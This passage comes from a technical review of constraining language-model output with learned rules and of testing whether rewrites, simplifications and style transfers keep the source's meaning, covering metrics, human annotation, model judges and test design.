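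The 2026 tests support this only in part. Some newer models lost little or no performance when they had to use a format, so imposing rules on them does less harm. But the tests don't show that rules are unnecessary. Format is also an easy case because JSON is very common in training data, and even the best model in the ComplexIF tests often missed a requirement.

Rules are useful at high volume because a model that is right 99.9% of the time still produces 1,000 invalid outputs in a million. Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 test outputs without a single failure, and would have to repeat the test after every change to the model or the service. A correct mask gives that assurance for any model, provided the output finishes within the token limit. An auditor can also read the rule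 and see which version was in force on a given day. An auditor can read a prompt too, but can't tell from it whether the model obeyed.

That assurance covers only what the rule checks. For example, a mask built from Autogrammar's lenient CloudWatch grammar would guarantee much less than "valid" usually means. GPT-5.4 nano's placeholder answers show that output can satisfy a grammar and still be useless.

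Better models probably change at what stage a rule should be applied more than whether it is needed. With a weak model that rarely produces valid text, a mask prevents many failed attempts. If 99.9% of outputs pass, a program can let the model write freely, check the result and retry the rare failure, which takes almost no extra computation and causes negligible distortion. The check also logs each rejected text, so there is a record of gaps in the rules. The program needs a fallback for inputs on which the model fails every time, because repeated attempts at the same hard input aren't independent.

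A stronger model is likely to know more SQL, but it can't know an unpublished query language or a company's unwritten habits unless someone supplies them. Learning those rules from the corpus is useful even if the operator never builds a mask, because the rules can be put in the prompt and used to test the output.

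## Testing whether the original meaning survives

A mask can guarantee that a text obeys a rule about form, but such a rule doesn't limit what the text claims. Suppose a program compares news reports with their headlines and learns that headlines drop qualifying words such as "may" and "some". The rule turns "The drug may reduce pain in some adults" into "The drug reduces pain in adults". The output obeys the rule, reads well and stays close to the original wording, but it makes a stronger claim. The source leaves open whether the drug works and limits any benefit to some adults, while the short version implies that it works for adults in general.

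Faithfulness involves two checks. The source must support everything in the output, and the output must keep what matters in the source. As proportions, these are:

support = supported claims in the output / all claims in the output

retention = essential source claims kept in the output / all essential source claims

The shortened drug sentence fails the support check. "The drug may have an effect" passes that check but fails the retention check, because it no longer mentions pain. Either check alone is easy to pass. A text with no claims passes the support check, and a copy of the source with invented claims added passes the retention check. An unchanged copy passes both, so a test also needs a separate score for whether the rewriting made the intended changes.

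### Six ways to measure one sentence

Word overlap is the easiest measure to compute. One version doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. The source has eight words and the shortened version has six. They share five if "reduce" and "reduces" count as different words, so the overlap is 10/14, or 71%. The table lists the overlap for this output and three others, along with each output's logical relation to the source.

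| Output | Word overlap | Source implies output | Output implies source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces pain in adults | 71% | no | yes |
| The drug may increase pain in some adults | 88% | no | no |
| The drug may have an effect | 43% | yes | no |
| In certain adults, the medicine might ease pain | 50% | yes | yes |

The output that reverses the claim has the highest overlap, and the only faithful one ranks third. Overlap detects large deletions and complete changes of topic, but it gives "may" no more weight than "the".

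Embedding similarity handles synonyms better. A program computes the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for identical texts. But the cosine is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't distinguish a rewrite that strengthens a claim from one that weakens it. It can also be low for a good rewrite. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) reports a cosine of only 0.447 between "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." A threshold high enough to block subtle errors would probably block many faithful rewrites too.

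An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Running it from source to output tests whether the source supports the output, and running it from output to source tests whether the output retains what the source said. The shortened drug sentence passes the retention test, because if a drug reduces pain in adults, it may reduce pain in some adults. The sentence fails the support test, but the right label is "neither", since the source doesn't rule out that the drug works for everyone. A filter that blocks only contradictions would therefore let it through. The retention test can also be too strict, because it fails any output that omits a detail, however trivial, unless someone first lists the claims that matter.

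Question answering compares the texts piece by piece. A program writes questions about one text, answers them from both and compares the answers. Questions about the source test whether the output kept its content, and questions about the output test whether the source supports it. "What does the drug reduce?" gets the answer "pain" from both versions. "In whom?" gets "some adults" and "adults", which a lenient comparison would accept as a match. "Is the effect certain?" would reveal the missing "may", but a program that builds its questions around nouns, names and dates would not generate that question. The method is better at finding a lost date or a changed name in a long document.

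A language model acting as judge can, in principle, notice all these changes, but it may say yes too quickly if asked only "Is the meaning the same?" It is better to ask the judge to list each claim in the output, quote the passage that supports it, and report any change in certainty, quantity or scope. Human raters need similar guidance. Someone who gives the whole sentence one score from 1 to 5 may well choose 4, since most of the content is intact. Asking raters to mark the changed words makes the missing "may" harder to overlook.

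### Marking errors edit by edit

*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces SALSA, a procedure for evaluating simplified sentences edit by edit. An annotator marks each edit and notes whether the sentence now contains less, more, the same or different information. The annotator then assigns the edit to one of 21 types of success, error or trivial change, and rates its effect from 1 to 3. Six trained students produced 19,000 annotations of 840 simplifications written by language models and people.

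About 16% of the models' edits were errors. The rate was 9% for GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt, and 6% for the human writers. If a sentence has ten independent edits, each with a 9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. The actual figure for GPT-3.5 and MUSS, a smaller model trained on paraphrases, was 63%. Some of these errors made a sentence clumsy without changing its meaning.

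Most automatic checks would miss one error that GPT-4 made. The source reported that grocery inflation in the United Kingdom had reached a record 17.1%. GPT-4 kept the number, the country and the topic, but wrote that the cost of groceries "has increased to a record 17.1%", which turns a rate of increase into a price level.

The annotators didn't always mark the same edits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.75 for deletions, 0.53 for paraphrases and 0.15 for substitutions that add information. The low agreement on these substitutions is worrying for a faithfulness test, although some of the disagreement arose because annotators often labeled them as insertions. Annotators could also agree on where a deletion was but disagree about whether it did harm. When a rewrite shortened "director Samuel Fuller" to "Samuel Fuller", some called it a bad deletion and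 others found it appropriate. Whether the word "director" is essential depends on what the reader already knows.

Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, consider SALSA too complicated to give consistent results, so they used seven error types that annotators can identify without training in linguistics. Three advanced learners of English labelled 900 outputs from GPT-4 and 900 from Control-T5, a smaller model trained for simplification, and discussed each case until they agreed. They found at least one error in 182 of GPT-4's outputs and 329 of Control-T5's. The table groups the errors by their effect.

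| Error | GPT-4 | Control-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder words or sentence structure | 108 | 19 |
| Changed meaning | 83 | 191 |
| Important name replaced by a vague reference | 14 | 104 |
| Invented or unrelated content | 10 | 43 |
| Repetition | 0 | 7 |

Half of GPT-4's errors made the sentence harder to read but not unfaithful. In the three rows about meaning, GPT-4 had 107 errors and Control-T5 had 338, so the two systems differed more in faithfulness than in total errors.

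However, the error scheme mostly checks whether the source supports the output, and it has no category for lost information. This matters for Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors simplified. In a separate task, annotators rated how well each output preserved the meaning, from 1 to 3, and these ratings also reflected lost information. Control-T5 averaged 1.16 on Newsela, so at least 84% of its ratings were the lowest possible, yet only 115 of its 300 sampled Newsela outputs received an error label. In one case, the source reported Obama saying that children still fail to meet their full potential, even if no mobs keep young black women from higher education. Control-T5 kept only the part beginning with "even if".

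Reaching agreement through discussion has a drawback too, because it hides how often the annotators disagreed at first. Researchers can avoid this by recording each person's labels before any discussion.

### How well automatic metrics match human judgement

Heineman and colleagues compared six metrics with the annotators' scores on 140 simplifications. BERTScore matches words by their embeddings. COMET-MQM was trained on ratings of translations, and LENS on ratings of simplified sentences. LENS-SALSA is LENS trained further on the SALSA annotations. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation. "Conceptual errors" are errors in edits that change the ideas in a sentence, such as a bad deletion or a false explanation.

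| Metric | All edits | Conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| SARI | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| LENS | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| LENS-SALSA | 0.45 | 0.11 |

LENS-SALSA was the best metric for simplification overall but the second worst for conceptual errors. Even BERTScore's correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the annotators' scores. With 140 texts, the order of the metrics is uncertain, but none comes close to replacing an annotator. Finding the exact words that are wrong was also hard, and the best classifier that Heineman and colleagues trained for this had an F1 score of 39.5 out of 100.

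Metrics detect changes in meaning better when the changes are large. Wu and Arase measured the correlation between BERTScore and annotators' judgments of whether an output had kept its meaning. For Control-T5 it was 0.70, but it fell to 0.35 without Newsela, where that model deleted so much. For GPT-4 it was 0.17, or 0.07 without Newsela. GPT-4's correlation was low partly because the model had few bad outputs to detect, since comparing equal numbers of good and bad outputs raised the 0.17 to 0.33. Still, a metric tested on a weak model may be of little use for checking a strong one, whose errors are rarer and subtler.

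Comparing outputs with human-written versions can make it harder to judge whether the meaning survives. The editors' versions in Newsela scored only 1.67 out of 3 for preserving meaning, because the editors cut a great deal. A metric based on similarity to these versions therefore gives higher scores to outputs that cut content. On Newsela, Control-T5 scored 23.5 on BLEU and GPT-4 scored 13.7, although people rated GPT-4's outputs far higher for meaning, at 2.66 compared with 1.16 for Control-T5.

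A crude rule learned from a corpus can score well on SARI without preserving the original meaning. *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (Kumar, Mou and colleagues, 2020) includes a baseline that deletes every word occurring 250 times or fewer in the simple sentences of the training corpus. Its SARI score of 28.39 beat five of the ten trained systems in the comparison. Its BLEU score was only 11.79, but BLEU can also reward a trivial method, since returning the source unchanged scored 21.30, higher than six of the ten. Drug names are usually rare, so the deletion rule would often remove the subject of a medical sentence.

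The choice of metric can also change which system scores best. Lai and colleagues compared five ways of getting Llama 3 8B to make informal sentences formal. One of them, PNMA, ranked first for keeping content on LaBSE, an embedding model (0.79), last on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings (0.002), and fourth on an embedding model trained on paraphrases. Lai and colleagues stress that the metrics broadly agree that their own method loses some content, but a team choosing among the other methods could pick a different one depending on the metric. The paper also names LaBSE as its main measure, but the scores in its main results are identical to those it lists elsewhere for the paraphrase model.

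Using many metrics doesn't help if none of them measures whether the meaning survived. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) applied 57 metrics to arguments that language models had rewritten to improve them. The models shortened the longer texts by about 5% to 37% on average, often merged sentences, and made the tone of the English texts more negative. An argument's conclusion can change or stay the same whether or not its length and tone change, so these figures don't show whether the rewrites preserved it.

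### Model judges and the limits of human agreement

In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) had GPT-4 and people rate samples of 50 outputs on a scale of 1 to 5. The task was to turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. The table shows the ratings for three systems in English.

| System | Content: people | Content: GPT-4 | Fluency: people | Fluency: GPT-4 |
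|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 4.98 | 4.58 | 4.92 | 3.92 |
| Mistral 7B with examples | 4.78 | 4.28 | 4.82 | 3.98 |
| Earlier specialised model | 4.94 | 4.26 | 4.60 | 3.56 |

GPT-4 was stricter than the human raters and ranked the specialised model last for content, while they ranked it second. The human scores are so close that their order means little. Mukherjee and colleagues found decent agreement between GPT-4 and people in English but weaker agreement in Hindi. Current models are probably better judges, so these results are mainly a reason to test a judge in the language where it will be used.

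The content scores also show how loosely style transfer researchers can use the word "content". This task treats sentiment as part of the style, so a model answer turns a remark that Matt was not very helpful into one that he was. For the same reason, people gave the outputs nearly full marks for content even though they reverse what the customer said, so such ratings can't be reused to test whether a rewrite is faithful.

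More recent evidence comes from the related task of checking claims. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open-weight models whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim, before and after a language model reworded the claim. Accuracy mostly held steady. But when the rewording made the claims more cautious, all eleven models answered "supported" more often, even for claims that the evidence refuted, where the increase ranged from 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points.

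Some of that shift is reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is true in more situations than "46.6%". But the shift could mislead someone who uses a model to compare two rule sets. If one set adds hedges and the other removes them, the model may favour the first even when both outputs misstate the source. The experiment didn't test judges on rewritten texts and their sources, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

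Wu and colleagues also had four researchers in language processing judge 282 of the rewrites, all produced by prompts that asked the model to preserve the meaning. The researchers accepted 81.8%. Their agreement was low by Cohen's kappa (0.25) but substantial by Gwet's AC1 (0.71). Kappa is low partly because two people who each accept 82% of rewrites at random would agree about 70% of the time. For two raters, both figures correspond to agreement on slightly under 80% of cases. At that level, when one person rejects a rewrite, the other also rejects it only about four times in ten.

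Disagreement this large between human readers limits what any test of a metric can show. A metric that flagged the same rewrites as a careful second reader would still seem to miss more than half of the errors the first reader marked. A fairer test compares the metric's agreement with each reader to the readers' agreement with each other.

### Checking a text against a database

Faithfulness is easier to test when the source is a set of records, because the claims are already separate. Suppose a café's records list a riverside location, meals at £10 to £15 and a ban on dogs. The system generates, "The café is by the river, meals cost £10 to £15, and dogs are welcome." The records support two of the text's three statements, so support is 2/3. The text keeps two of the three recorded facts, so retention is also 2/3.

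A program can search the text for the recorded values, which works well for prices, dates and phone numbers if it treats "12" and "twelve" as equal. But a correct value can end up in the wrong role. For example, a template from Wiseman and colleagues described a pub as providing "riverside food". A stricter check turns each record into a short sentence, such as "The café does not allow dogs", and uses an entailment model to test whether the finished text implies it. If it doesn't, the text has lost or changed the fact. The model can also find unsupported statements in the text, which are those that the record sentences together don't imply.

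When rules generate the whole text, a reviewer can also check the rules. People still need to read samples of the output because the rules can omit facts, as Lango and Dušek's programs did in 6% of their outputs.

### Style against content

A system can score well on content by barely changing the text. When Lai and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make polite sentences impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. A style classifier rated 14.8% of the outputs as impolite, and the average content score was 89.1 out of 100. Their steering method, which switches off parts of the network that respond only to the original style, raised the share rated impolite to 23.3% but lowered the content score to 82.5.

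Copying explains much of the apparent 6.6-point loss. An exact copy scores 100, so the outputs Llama changed must have averaged about 83.5. Reporting the share of exact copies and the content score without them would make the comparison more informative.

Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, give the trade-off an explicit form. Their system, StyleMC, rewrites a text x to match an author's writing samples y by searching for versions with a high probability under

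p(x | y) ∝ exp(−Σ_i α_i E_i).

The four penalties E_i are for text that is improbable under a language model adapted to the author, distance from the author's style, loss of similarity in meaning, and the number of changed tokens. The weights α set how much each penalty counts, so raising the weight on style makes the system accept larger changes in meaning.

Fluency is also part of the trade-off. Khan and colleagues note that people often choose words a language model finds unlikely. Like Messner and Lippincott, they therefore compare the output's perplexity with that of the author's own writing rather than aiming for low perplexity. To protect the content, they also forbid changes to nouns, which improved their results. That restriction wouldn't help with the drug sentence, which already keeps the nouns "drug", "pain" and "adults". Gero and colleagues' outputs also kept the content words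 but lost the claim.

Combining style and content scores into a single average can hide a failure in either one. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to remove toxic language from English text, ChatGLM2 produced clean text 96.2% of the time but often lost the content, with a similarity to the source of only 47.6 out of 100. BLOOM had a similarity of 76.1 but produced clean text just 8.6% of the time. Averaging these two scores with BLEU gave ChatGLM2 50.4 and BLOOM 41.2.

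Plotting both scores for several rule strengths is more useful than comparing methods at one setting. One axis shows the share of outputs in the target style, and the other shows the share that pass both faithfulness checks. For a soft rule, each point is a different weight. For hard rules, it can be a different number of active rules. Suppose the rules reach the style in 80% of outputs and keep the meaning in 90%, while a prompt reaches the style in 70% and keeps the meaning in 95%. Neither is clearly better. If a stronger prompt reaches the style in 80% and keeps the meaning in 93%, the prompt is better at that level of style, but the result could differ when 95% of outputs are in the target style.

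The trade-off between simplicity and preserving meaning applies most directly to different settings of one system, and a better system can improve on both. On Newsela, annotators rated GPT-4's sentences slightly simpler than the editors' versions (2.82 against 2.76) and much closer to the source in meaning.

### Designing a sound test

A test of learned rules should run the same model on the same sources with and without the rules. It also needs a third condition with the rules written in the prompt, because a good prompt may achieve the same result with less effort. The unchanged source is a useful fourth condition, since any metric that gives it a good score can't measure rewriting. The sources must come from documents that weren't used to learn the rules or choose their strength. Splitting by document is safer than splitting by sentence, because sentences from one document often repeat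 the same facts and phrases.

Each output should then get separate scores for obeying the rules, faithfulness and fluency. A program can usually check the rules. For faithfulness, the sources should include plenty of sentences in which a small change does serious damage. These are some examples:

| What to check | Source | Unfaithful output |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The trial did not show a benefit | The trial showed a benefit |
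| Quantity | Prices rose by up to 5% | Prices rose by 5% |
| Names | Ortiz replaced Lindqvist | Lindqvist replaced Ortiz |
| Hedges | The drug may reduce pain | The drug reduces pain |

The two sentences about Ortiz and Lindqvist have a word overlap of 100%, so that measure can't distinguish them. Counting names can't either, although Kumar and colleagues' simplifier uses such a count, along with a minimum cosine similarity, to preserve meaning.

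At least two people should review the outputs independently, without knowing which condition produced them, and mark the words that cause any problem. To save time, they can concentrate on sources where the rules changed the output. Suppose the rules damaged the meaning in 18 of these cases and repaired it in 6. If damage and repair were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the rules probably do harm. An average similarity score could easily hide a difference that small.

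Automatic metrics can then extend the test to more outputs than people could read. Evaluators can use the reviewed sample to measure what share of unfaithful outputs a metric catches at a given threshold, and how many faithful ones it blocks. They should set the threshold on one part of the sample and test it on another.

In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences*, Llinas and Chrisochoides (August 2026) used prompts, not learned rules, to shorten 1,025 synthetic sentences so that a grammar-based sentiment classifier could process them. They scored form and content separately, as a sound test should. For form, they checked whether a parser could analyse each output. For content, they used MeaningBERT, a model that estimates how much meaning a rewrite preserves, to score each output out of 100. They also used FinBERT, a sentiment model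 for financial text, to check whether the output still had the right sentiment. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Prompt | Parser succeeded | MeaningBERT | Sentiment correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the sentence | 98.6% | 65.0 | 83% |
| Make it easy to parse | 98.9% | 69.5 | 87% |
| Split it into shorter sentences | 96.5% | 90.3 | 85% |

The prompt with the best parsing result had a much lower meaning score than the one with the worst. One source sentence said that the stock market had been performing exceptionally well, "driving up investor confidence". The second prompt reduced it to "Stock market has been performing well." This drops "exceptionally" and the effect on investor confidence, but it is still positive, so a sentiment check would not reject it.

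FinBERT's figures are also hard to interpret, because the study compared its classification of each output with the original label. If FinBERT would have misclassified the source sentence too, the error still counts against the rewrite. Running FinBERT on the unchanged sentences would have distinguished its own errors from those caused by rewriting. The final classifier was also a poor detector of lost meaning, because its best average accuracy was 55% on a task with two labels.

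Llinas and Chrisochoides acknowledge most of these gaps. They describe both models as proxies that don't fully assess whether negation, company names and claims survive. Their filter accepted outputs with a MeaningBERT score of at least 60, a threshold they hadn't tuned on separate data. They leave human ratings of faithfulness and a comparison with a rule-based rewriter to future work.
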